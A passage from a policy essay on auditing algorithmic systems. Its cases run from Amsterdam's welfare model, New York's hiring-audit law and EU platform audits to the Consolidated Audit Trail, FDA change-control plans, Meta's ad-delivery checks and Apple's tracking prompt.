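In Amsterdam, secrecy was a much smaller problem. The city built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed further investigation. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) describes the project in MIT Technology Review, which investigated it with the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

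The city described Smart Check in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, a public list of the algorithms Dutch authorities use. The model was trained on past applications and used 15 pieces of information about each applicant. An employee checked the applications it flagged. Before trying the model on new applicants, the city checked it for bias by characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality.

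The tests revealed bias, so the city revised the model and then piloted it on live applications. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, some biases remained, including one against women, and the city eventually scrapped the system. The Pulitzer Center, which also published the investigation, says the pilot showed that the model was neither fair nor effective. After a public records request, the city gave the journalists several versions of the model and data from the pilot.

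The city had full access to its own model, wanted it to be fair and tested it in advance, but still couldn't predict how it would treat new applicants, so opacity wasn't the only obstacle. The prediction may have failed because the new applicants differed from the past applicants in the model's data. Correcting a model for one group can also change its errors for others. The case supports the third premise of Prabhu's argument, that some operations prove harmful only after someone has performed them.

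Smart Check is also a success for auditing, since the city found the problem in a limited trial and stopped. It did much less damage than SyRI, the secret fraud-detection system that a Dutch court halted in 2020. But the outcome depended on a city government willing to abandon a project after years of work. A company might have kept a similar result quiet.

### Equal totals in Barcelona

An audit can also miss a problem by measuring only the final result. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examines Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency. Its staff search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, then make a shortlist and send it to the employer. The study covers about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies between 2017 and 2022.

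Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. An audit of these totals alone would have missed differences between types of job. For full-time jobs, the agency shortlisted 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men, an impact ratio of 0.76. The ratio was 0.79 for jobs with mid-range salaries, while women did slightly better than men for part-time jobs. The data also contained almost no candidates over 55, although they made up almost 16% of the city's workforce. Comparing selection rates could not have revealed this gap, because there were too few older candidates to compare.

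The agency's records made these findings possible, but they weren't enough to explain them. TalentClue's maker didn't disclose its matching method or any fairness tests, even to the agency. Staff kept no record of their search terms, and the data lacked candidates' qualifications. Galdón-Clavell therefore couldn't say whether the software, the staff or differences between the candidates caused the gaps. The same person can appear in many pairings, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. Galdón-Clavell also runs the firm that carried out the audit, and so has a commercial interest in showing that simpler audits are inadequate. Even so, the figures are a good reason to test each stage of a process as well as the overall result.

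### New York's hiring law

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Local Law 144 covers tools that score, rank or classify people for jobs or promotion. Each year, an employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor to calculate impact ratios by sex and race, and must post a summary on its website. The employer must also tell applicants about the tool.

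The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The law also covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Because coverage depends on how the tool is used, two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit.

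For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers a few months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Outsiders can't tell whether the employers without a report broke the law, because those employers might not use such software, might have decided that the law didn't apply, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

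Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but employers had a reason to publish selectively, because a low ratio could help an applicant sue for discrimination. The highest fine for not publishing is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit could cost much more. Auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% of them had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. One audit can contain dozens of ratios, so a single low ratio was enough to put an audit in that group. They also found that the numbers were often based on poor data. Employers may pool their records with those of others who use the same tool, so an applicant often can't tell how much of an audit describes the employer that posted it. If there are too few real records, the auditor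 may use test data instead. This data sometimes consisted of random numbers, which can't show how a tool treats people.

Missing information was more common and affected 83% of the audits. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the true rate for women would be 45 ÷ 120, or 37.5%, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues made the same calculation for the audits that disclosed how many people had missing information, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in this worst case. Under the more realistic assumption that these people resembled the other applicants, the figure was 28%.

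The city's rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and Wright and colleagues found that auditors had omitted a fifth of all ratios for this reason. The rule has a sound statistical basis, since a ratio based on a handful of people is mostly noise. But it leaves Native Americans and Pacific Islanders with little protection. Pooling several years of data for them would probably be better than publishing nothing.

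New York City did little to enforce its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the first two years of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to complain, 75% of their calls never reached the department.

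The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how algorithmic hiring tools affect employees. The original law has had some effect, since one company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city.

New York's experience is better evidence against this law than against compulsory audits in general. The auditors' calculations were simple. The law failed mainly because employers could decide whether it applied to them, a bad result had no direct consequence, and hardly anyone checked whether they complied. A legislature could fix much of this by covering every tool that ranks applicants, requiring employers to send their audits to a public register, and setting a ratio below which they must investigate. Getting auditors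 the information they need would be harder, because the law binds employers while software companies hold much of the data.

### Audits of Europe's largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids some of these weaknesses. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that the European Commission designates these services, so a company can't exempt itself by describing its software differently. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox to the list.

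Every year, each company must assess whether its service creates "systemic risks", such as spreading illegal content or harming children, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. It must also pay an independent auditor to check whether it has met its obligations. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't have sold the company related services in the previous year. The company must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises, publish the report and respond to any recommendations. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules.

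The standard is much vaguer than an impact ratio. The act doesn't specify how much harmful content is too much, or how to weigh children's safety against freedom of expression. An auditor can fairly easily confirm that a company has assessed a risk, but it is much harder to judge whether the company's response was good enough. The company also chooses the auditor, which the Gujarat experiment suggests is a mistake. A yearly report may soon be out of date, which is one argument for continuous monitoring.

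The reports are public, but *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes them as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. Its publisher, Tech Policy Press, has built a library that lets people search the reports with an AI assistant and trace each answer to a page. The library should make companies easier to compare, but it can't supply facts that a company left out.

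The act therefore gives outside researchers access to data as well. They can study what is already public on a platform, and since October 2025 they have been able to apply through a national regulator for internal data on systemic risks. Companies can object if disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides. With this access, researchers like Ali and colleagues might not have to buy ads to learn how a platform distributes them. They would also depend less on the company than an auditor it pays does.

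In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. It was the first time the Commission had found a company in breach of the act. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join X's owner in trying to overturn the fine.

Enforcement has since extended to the design of the platforms. On 6 November 2026, the EU told TikTok to change how its feed recommends videos (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). On 3 December it turned to how Meta lets people report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram (Euronews, *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules*, 2026). These cases show that a regulator can challenge the design of a complex, fast-moving system. They are weaker evidence that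 the yearly audits work, because the Commission had been investigating both companies itself since 2024.

Access for researchers has come slowly. The Commission opened its investigation of X in December 2023 and accepted the company's plan for complying with the rules on transparency and data access in July 2026. *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (Executive Digest, 2026) reports that X has six months to carry out the plan, so researchers will have waited more than three years if it meets the deadline.

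## Systems that change while they are being checked

By the time researchers get the data they want from X, its feed will probably have changed many times. Prabhu treats real-time analysis as an obstacle to oversight, but "real-time" can mean at least three things, each of which disrupts a different part of an audit.

- **Speed.** A system may act before anyone can review its decisions, as in advertising auctions that take a tenth of a second. An auditor can still test it and study its records, but she can't step in before a bad decision takes effect.
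- **Updating.** Its builders may keep changing the system, so an auditor's findings may be correct about a version that they no longer use.
- **Tailoring.** Each person may get a different result at each moment. An auditor who looks only at her own phone then has a sample of one.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented example of how fast these systems can change comes from the US stock market. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main share indices fell about 5% in five minutes and recovered soon afterwards. Prices of more than 300 shares and funds fell by over 60%, and some that had been worth more than $30 sold for a penny or less.

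The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, jointly investigated the market events of 6 May 2010. They released preliminary findings on 18 May and final findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) explains why the final report took so long.

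Investigators suspected that buyers had suddenly withdrawn. To check, they needed the order books, which list outstanding offers to buy and sell. By early July the CFTC had analysed the order book for the E-Mini, a futures contract based on the S&P 500 share index. The SEC needed the books for thousands of shares, which traded on many exchanges and private venues. The existing records came in different formats, and staff could not remove all the duplicate orders or put events from different sources in the right sequence. They combined more than 5.3 billion records from four exchanges and took nearly five months to rebuild an estimated 90% of the day's activity.

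The reconstruction showed that buyers disappeared first from the futures market and then from the stock market. The final report linked the worst of the fall to one investment firm's automated program, which was selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. In 2015 US prosecutors also charged Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year.

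Much of the delay came from scattered data rather than the speed of trading. The CFTC had a smaller job, with one contract to study instead of thousands of stocks, but it also started with a complete order book. The SEC's difficulty therefore supports Prabhu's first premise, about data held by many parties, at least as much as his point about real-time analysis.

During the crash, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange where the E-Mini trades did work in time. It paused trading in the contract for five seconds, after which prices steadied and then began to rise. No official could have studied the market and ordered that pause in time, but people at the exchange had decided beforehand what would trigger it.

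Regulators extended this approach to individual shares. Exchanges now block trades too far above or below a share's average price over the previous five minutes, and halt trading if the price stays at the limit. But on 24 August 2015 these limits caused more than 1,200 halts, which made it harder for traders to work out what some funds were worth.

Since 2011, SEC rules have also required brokers to set their own limits and block orders that exceed them before the orders reach an exchange. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital forgot to install new software on one of its eight servers. Old code on that server sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The rule was sensible, but nobody had made sure that Knight followed it, and the SEC fined the firm $12 million for inadequate controls.

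### The Consolidated Audit Trail

In 2012 the SEC responded to the slow reconstruction by requiring the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build a single database of orders called the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). It records each order from the moment a customer places it until it is filled or canceled. Brokers and exchanges label the same order differently, so the CAT links their labels and gives the linked set one identifier.

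The SEC first proposed that firms should report in real time, but it settled for the next morning. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) sets out the current timetable:

| Deadline | What must happen |
| --- | --- |
| 8 a.m., one day after the trade | Firms report their data |
| Noon, one day after | The operator tells firms about errors |
| 8 a.m., two days after | Regulators can see the raw data |
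| 8 a.m., three days after | Firms send corrections |
| 8 a.m., six days after | Regulators can see the corrected, linked data |

With this database, a reconstruction like the one in 2010 could start within about a week. However, the CAT can't stop a crash that lasts five minutes, and it includes shares and options but not futures, where buyers first disappeared in 2010.

The SEC approved the detailed plan for the system in 2016, and the exchanges reported in July 2024 that they had fully implemented it, more than 14 years after the crash. InvestmentNews' *Court strikes down SEC CAT funding plan, puts broker-dealer costs under fire* reports that building the system had cost $518 million by the end of 2022, almost eight times the original estimate.

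Running it has also cost far more than planned:

| | Expected in 2016 | Later figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Records a year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion in 2024 |
| Operating cost a year | $55.8 million | $248 million in the first budget for 2025, $156 million in the budget for 2026 |

The number of records grew more than tenfold, while the first 2025 budget was only about four and a half times the estimate. If the two counts of records are comparable, each record costs less than the SEC expected. The total is high largely because computers now send so many orders and price quotes. Options quotes alone rose from 8.8 billion on a typical day in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. An overseer that records everything has to pay for this growth but cannot control how many quotes traders send.

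The SEC has since cut costs by relaxing the deadlines for linking records and, in 2026, letting the exchanges delete data after three years. Prosecutors charged Sarao almost five years after the crash, so under the new rule the CAT's records of a similar crash could be gone before anyone was charged, unless investigators had already copied them.

Privacy was another objection. The American Securities Association, a trade group, called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". In January 2026 the SEC ended the collection of customers' names and other personal details. Regulators can still use a code to follow one customer's trades across brokers, but they have to get the customer's name from another source.

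The dispute over who should pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) has reached the courts. Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) reports that a federal appeals court struck down the funding arrangement in July 2025 but left the database intact. The SEC approved another arrangement in March 2026, under which brokers can't be billed after March 2028. The American Securities Association and the trading firm Citadel Securities are challenging that one too, and SIFMA, another financial trade body, supports them in its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026). A separate lawsuit disputes the SEC's authority to require the CAT at all.

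On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the database. Randall (2026) reports in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* that the SEC would repeal the 2012 rule, have firms send substantially the same data to it or an organisation it chooses, and ask Congress for the money. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) adds that the public can comment until 25 January 2027 and that the SEC has set no date for a final rule.

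The proposal would also require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. Two firms' clocks could then differ by up to 100 milliseconds, long enough for a fast trader to place and cancel many orders. So even a complete record may not show who acted first.

### When a passed test goes out of date

Suppose the analytics firm updates its driving formula every day, and an auditor confirms on day 0 that bus journeys don't raise anyone's score. If each update has a 1% chance of breaking that rule, the chance of at least one breach within 90 updates is

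1 − 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 0.60

or about 60%. The chance depends heavily on how risky each update is and how long the auditor stays away.

| Chance that an update breaks the rule | Within 7 updates | Within 90 updates | Within 365 updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 7% | 60% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 9% | 31% |

The calculation assumes that the updates are independent, meaning that one bad update makes another neither more nor less likely. Real failures often occur together because they share a cause, such as a faulty supply of data. Without the assumption of independence, the chance of a breach could be anywhere from 1%, if all 90 updates always passed or failed together, to 90%, if no two ever failed in the same period.

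A second visit on day 90 might not help much. If each update replaces the whole formula, the version in use that day has only a 1% chance of breaking the rule, whatever happened on day 20. The auditor would probably find nothing wrong and miss the earlier breach. She would do better to require the firm to keep every version, so she could test the formula that set the porter's premium in January.

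Testing each update before release would help more. If the test caught nine bad updates in ten, the risk per update would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and the risk over 90 updates from 60% to 9%.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, uses a similar approach for software that changes. Normally a device maker must return to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For AI software that improves with new data, this could mean a new application every few months. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024.

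A plan has three parts. The first describes the changes the maker intends. The second explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release it, and gives the scores a new version must reach. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will control those risks.

For example, the maker of software that looks for strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new kinds of scanner. The plan could require each new version to find at least 95% of the strokes in a set of test images, without raising more false alarms than before. Only a version that passes can go to hospitals without another application to the FDA. The maker also has to go back to the FDA if it wants the software to look for tumours.

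This approach keeps a checkpoint, but the FDA approves a range of future versions and the test for telling good ones from bad, instead of a single version. It works best when people can agree on what a correct answer is, as they usually can for strokes.

However, the maker runs the tests itself. If each poor version had a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the results were independent, a maker that tried 20 of them would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through. The FDA therefore needs to know whether the final version passed, how many versions failed, and how often the maker reuses its test images.

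A state insurance department could take the same approach to driving scores by letting the analytics firm refit its formula every week, as long as bus journeys raised the score no more than one time in twenty. But whoever wrote the plan would have to anticipate that bus journeys could affect the score.

### The same groceries at different prices

Tailored results are hard to audit because a shopper sees only her own price. If she checks again an hour later and finds a different one, she can't tell whether the shop has changed the price for everybody.

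In September 2025 the magazine publisher Consumer Reports, the think tank Groundwork Collaborative and the news organisation More Perfect Union avoided this problem in their tests of Instacart, an American grocery delivery service. They had 437 volunteers in four cities put the same items from the same shops into their online baskets at the same time and record the prices. Any differences between volunteers in the same test therefore could not be due to the shop or the time of day.

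Almost three-quarters of the items had more than one price. The highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. At one shop in Washington, a carton of eggs cost some volunteers $3.99 and others as much as $4.79. The price of a whole basket varied by about 7%.

If a shop charges one customer in ten more for eggs, there is a 59% chance that five test shoppers will all miss the higher price, but with 40 the chance falls to about 1.5%.

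The test showed that prices differed, but not why. Instacart said that retailers were running short, random price experiments and that it didn't use shoppers' personal data to set the prices. The results are consistent with this explanation. To rule out personal pricing, the organisers would have needed accounts that differed in one respect at a time, as the advertisements did in the Facebook study.

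How much harm the prices did also depends on why they differed. The organisers estimated that such differences could cost a household about $1,200 a year. That is plausible if the same household always gets the higher prices, but if each price is random, a regular shopper's gains and losses should mostly cancel out.

The organisers published their findings on 9 December 2025. Within days, Reuters reported that the FTC was investigating Instacart's pricing, and on 22 December the company stopped letting retailers run these price tests. In January 2026 New York's attorney general asked Instacart for more information. New York had recently started requiring companies to tell customers when an algorithm sets a price using their personal data. That law wouldn't apply to random prices, so without the shoppers' test they might have stayed hidden even if Instacart had fully complied.

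Outsiders with no access to Instacart's systems ended a national practice in less than two weeks. But they had no power over the company and depended on bad publicity. They would also have to recruit hundreds of people again to find out whether the practice had resumed.

### Checking every housing advertisement

A company can check its own system much more often than volunteers can. Meta agreed to do this for housing advertisements in June 2022, when it settled the US Justice Department's lawsuit over discrimination on Facebook. It paid a penalty of about $115,000, then the legal maximum, and stopped using a tool that found new audiences resembling an advertiser's existing customers. It also agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System, which works roughly like this:

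1. An advertiser chooses whom it wants to reach. Everyone who fits is the eligible audience.
2. Once enough people have seen the advertisement, the system compares them with the eligible audience by sex and estimated race. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes, and adds noise to the totals to protect individuals.
3. If one group is seeing the advertisement too rarely, the system adjusts Meta's bids to show it to more people in that group.
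4. It repeats the comparison and adjustment while the advertisement is running.

In January 2023 the two sides agreed on numerical targets. For most housing advertisements, the actual audience had to differ from the eligible audience by no more than 10% in 91.7% of cases for sex and 81.0% for estimated race. If half of the eligible people were women, for example, an audience that was 57% female would be within the 10% limit. Meta had to report its results every four months, and an outside consulting firm, Guidehouse, verified them.

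This check overcomes much of the difficulty with real-time systems because it keeps pace with the advertising, continues after Meta changes its software, and uses the whole audience instead of a sample. The government did not have to understand the delivery algorithm because it had set a limit on the results.

But Meta could meet the limit without making housing advertisements easier to see, as Basileal Imana and colleagues pointed out in a 2025 study of the system. The targets count how often people see an advertisement rather than how many different people see it, and Meta can close a gap by showing it less to the favoured group. In experiments with real advertisements, the system reduced the differences, but advertisers paid more per person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The researchers also tested a simpler method that evened out the audience at a lower cost.

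The court's supervision was also due to end on 27 June 2026, four years after it approved the settlement. The agreement doesn't require Meta to meet the targets or pay for a reviewer after that. Meta has extended the system to job and credit advertisements and may keep it, but outsiders checking how well it still worked would mostly have to go back to buying advertisements and measuring who saw them.

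### Logs and monitoring under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires some continuous oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit.

The system must automatically record events that help people trace how it works and notice when it becomes risky. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The provider must also plan how to collect and analyse information about the system's performance after it goes on sale, and the organisation using it must monitor it and tell the provider about risks. If a serious incident occurs, such as a breach of someone's fundamental rights, the provider must generally report it to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it.

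The act deals with updates much as the FDA does. A substantial change normally requires a new assessment of whether the system meets the rules. A system that keeps learning doesn't need one for changes that its provider specified in advance and included in the first assessment.

Six months is a short time to keep the logs. A job applicant who suspects discrimination may need longer than that to find a lawyer, and an auditor who comes once a year could find half of the year's records gone. The logs also stay with the companies, so a regulator usually has to ask for them. Storing them there costs far less than running a central database like the CAT, but it gives officials no early warning unless a company reports a problem.

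These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Most systems on the market by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly.

### Does speed defeat oversight?

A person who has to approve each decision before it takes effect cannot keep up with a fast system. In other cases, speed mostly makes oversight more expensive, and whether anyone will pay for it depends on the market. The CAT's $156 million budget is large for a regulator but small for a stock market where hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of shares change hands every day. The New York City department that enforces the hiring law could never pay for anything similar, but it could require employers to keep their software's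 old versions and results, which would cost much less.

Some auditing costs are also falling, because AI agents can now read logs or test each update, work that once needed a large staff. But companies can use the same technology to change their systems more often, so auditors may not catch up.

Money helps less when nobody has defined the harm. An exchange can halt trading automatically because someone has decided how far a price may fall, and Meta's system can correct an audience because the settlement limits how uneven that audience may be. No automatic check would have flagged the porter's bus journeys until somebody realised that the formula was counting passengers as drivers. The firm could then have written a test for that error and run it on every later update, but the porter would already have paid the higher premium.

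## Gatekeepers, rules on use, and liability

People who think governments can control big data have four good replies to Prabhu. A few companies may control points in the data chain that everyone else has to pass through. A law can govern how firms use data, no matter who collected it. A law can also bind every firm in the chain at once, or make a company pay for the harm its product does, even if nobody can explain how it happened.

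### Apple's tracking prompt

A gatekeeper is a firm, such as an app store operator or browser maker, that many others must go through to reach users or data. If the hospital porter has an iPhone, the weather app almost certainly came from Apple's App Store, and it runs on Apple's operating system. A rule that Apple builds into that system therefore binds the makers of all the porter's apps.

Apple did this in April 2021 with App Tracking Transparency (ATT). Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, a random code that different apps on the phone can read. If a weather app and a shopping app both send the code to a broker, the broker knows that the journeys and the purchases belong to the same phone. Before ATT, apps could read the code unless the user had found a setting that prevented it. Now it works like this:

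1. An app that wants to track its user must ask permission through a prompt that Apple has mostly written.
2. If the user refuses, the phone gives the app a string of zeros instead of the code.
3. Apple's rules also forbid the app to recognise the phone in some other way, or to share the user's data with data brokers.

The phone withholds the code automatically, but Apple bans other kinds of tracking only through its conditions for developers, so Apple has to detect violations.

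Most iPhone users refused tracking. *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (Bian, Pagel and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that only 17% had agreed to it by March 2022. The figure may have risen since. PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026) quotes an industry average of 38% for early 2026, although such averages depend on which apps and users the analysts count.

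### What changed after 2021

In *Goodbye Tracking?*, Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022) obtained two versions of each of 1,759 iPhone apps, one from before the new rules and one that the developer had updated to comply. They searched the code for tracking libraries, which are ready-made components from advertising and analytics companies. Then they ran each app for 30 seconds without touching it and recorded the data it sent.

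| | Before ATT | After ATT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apps that sent the advertising identifier | 26.0% | 0% |
| Tracking libraries in the average app | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Tracking domains the average app contacted | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Apps that sent the phone's model | 60.2% | 74.5% |

The researchers had set the second phone to refuse all tracking, so the zero shows that refusing works. Apps may still use the identifier for people who agree to tracking.

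Apple controls what an app can do on the phone, but not what a company's servers do with the data afterwards. A company can combine a phone's model, language, software version and internet address into a "fingerprint" that often picks out one phone. Against Apple's rules, nine apps obtained a shared identifier of this kind from the servers of Umeng, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. Kollnig and colleagues told Apple in November 2021. When they checked again in February 2022, some of the apps were still fetching the identifier, and others had begun to encrypt the exchange so that the researchers could no longer read it.

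Even so, ATT seems to have reduced harm far down the chain. Because it applied to iPhones but not to Android phones, Bian and colleagues compared American postcodes with different shares of iPhone users, before and after April 2021. For every ten percentage points more iPhone users in a postcode, complaints to the federal consumer finance agency fell by 6.1% relative to other postcodes. The drop was concentrated in frauds that require personal data, such as account takeovers, while complaints about mortgages and student loans hardly changed.

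The estimated saving is roughly $274 million a year, about 2% of the $12.5 billion that Americans reported losing to fraud in 2024. The estimate is rough, and places with many iPhones differ from others in income and probably in how readily people complain. But complaints in both had followed similar trends until Apple introduced ATT. Since nobody had to find the fraudsters or the firms that leaked the data, this is good evidence that one well-placed control can protect people from companies the gatekeeper has never dealt with.

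Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2023), in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, found that the number of apps dipped after ATT but soon recovered, with no meaningful change in users' reviews. Advertising firms had predicted that ATT would badly damage the supply of apps. Small businesses that relied on Facebook advertisements may have stronger grounds for complaint. According to *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, people clicked 37% less often on the type of Meta advertisement that ATT affected most, and online shops that depended heavily on Meta lost revenue compared with those that didn't.

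ATT would have helped the porter only partly. The weather app could still read the phone's location, because it needs that to give a local forecast. Without the advertising identifier, the broker would have found it harder, though not impossible, to match the journeys to shopping records. If the porter had refused tracking, Apple's rules would have forbidden the weather company to sell the readings to the broker, but the sale takes place between the two companies' servers, where Apple can't see it.

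### Who watches Apple

Apple's definition of tracking covers linking data from different companies, so its use of data from its own services mostly falls outside the definition. For *Poor Privacy Practices Of The Apple App Store*, Leith (2026) intercepted the traffic between an iPhone in Ireland and Apple's servers. The App Store sent Apple a record of what the user viewed, searched for and tapped, along with identifiers that linked the record to the person and the device. Apple didn't ask for consent or offer a way to opt out. The first result of a search for "diabetes app" was an advertisement for a diabetes app.

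Matching an advertisement to the words someone has just typed is less intrusive than building a profile from many apps. Leith also tested only one older model of phone. But the App Store still worked after Leith blocked the reports, so Apple apparently didn't need them to provide the service.

Competition authorities have objected to this difference in treatment. In March 2025 the French authority fined Apple €150 million (Autorité de la concurrence, *Targeted advertising*). It accepted the aim of ATT but found Apple's implementation neither necessary nor proportionate. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) fined Apple another €98.6 million that December. Apple's prompt doesn't satisfy European privacy law, so other companies' apps had to ask for consent twice. The French authority found that this hurt small publishers most, because they depend on data from other firms, while the largest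 platforms have plenty of their own.

Germany's Bundeskartellamt warned Apple in February 2025 that the company might be favouring its own services, and settled the case in August 2026 without a fine. Apple must remove a warning hand and the word "tracking" from the prompt, and make its own consent prompt more similar to it. Publishers will get up to 4,000 characters to argue for personalised advertising, instead of a sentence or two. An independent trustee will monitor Apple for seven years. The settlement covers users in Germany, but Warsaw Business Journal's *UOKiK intervenes in Apple’s App Tracking Transparency policy* (2026) reports that Poland's authority ordered its own changes in October. Apple has two months to make them, according to Rzeczpospolita's *UOKiK nakazuje zmiany w iOS. Apple modyfikuje zasady prywatności i reklam* (2026).

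The German regulator agreed that even a dominant company may protect its users more than the law requires, as long as it doesn't treat competitors worse than itself. Dachwitz (2026), in *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen*, expects the new prompts to be longer and more complicated. An app that uses the full allowance of 4,000 characters would show users about 650 words, which take more than two minutes to read. The prompt worked partly because it was short, so treating publishers more fairly may well make it less useful to the porter.

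ATT is also a private rule that Apple can change. Apple exempted credit scoring, which a legislature might not have done. Kollnig and colleagues worried that one company seemed to have changed data protection in apps more than regulators had in years of effort. They suggested regulating the gatekeepers themselves.

### Opt-out signals in browsers

California will try this with browsers from 1 January 2027, when the California Opt Me Out Act of 2025 starts requiring anyone who develops or maintains a browser to include a setting for sending an opt-out signal. The best-known signal, Global Privacy Control, is a short message, sent with each request to a website, that the user doesn't want the site to sell or share their data. Businesses covered by the state's privacy law must already obey it. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case partly about ignoring the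 signal.

Few people could send the signal easily. Firefox and Brave had the setting when the act passed, but Chrome and Safari, the two most popular browsers, did not. The act doesn't require browser makers to turn the signal on, so users still have to find the setting and turn it on themselves. The act does let them refuse once instead of on every site.

This rule is unusually easy to check because there are only a few important browsers, and an official can install each one and look for the setting. It is harder to check whether websites obey the signal, because it is only a request, and a website can ignore it as easily as an advertising bidder can ignore a European user's consent string. An inspector who sends the signal can see whether a site still loads other companies' trackers, but not whether it later sells its customer list.

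Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier version in 2024 because it also covered phone operating systems. The act he signed leaves them out, so it doesn't affect the porter's weather app. *Exercising the CCPA Opt-out Right on Android* (2024) tested what happens when apps receive an opt-out signal. With the signal on and the advertising identifier off, 338 apps still recorded the user as "opted in" with the advertising network Vungle, and only 26 recorded the user as "opted out".

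### Rules on use

Gatekeepers restrict the flow of data. Many experts would rather leave the flow alone and regulate what comes out at the end.

In May 2014 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of scientists and engineers who advised Barack Obama, recommended in a report called *Big Data and Privacy* that policy pay more attention to uses of data and less to collection and analysis. By a "use" they meant an event that can harm a person or a group, usually when a program acts on data or on the results of an analysis. They expected limits on collection to do little for privacy, because an analyst may discover something sensitive in data long after it was collected.

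Under this approach, the rule applies when the insurer raises the porter's premium, so nobody has to predict the increase when the porter installs the app. A state could forbid insurers to set prices with scores that can't distinguish passengers from drivers.

The Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR) reached a related conclusion in April 2016. The Dutch government had asked it for advice on big data in security work, including whether the law should separate access to data from their use, as van der Sloot and van Schendel (2016) explain in *Ten Questions for Future Regulation of Big Data*. Broeders, Schrijvers and Hirsch Ballin (2017), in *Big Data and Security Policies*, summarise the council's answer. Stricter limits on collection would add more law to the stage that already has the most, and would destroy much of the benefit of big data. The council wanted to keep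 the existing limits and put new duties on analysis and use:

| Proposal | What a government agency would have to do |
| --- | --- |
| Duty of care in analysis | Keep its data up to date, correct for known bias, use sound statistical methods and be able to show how it reached a result |
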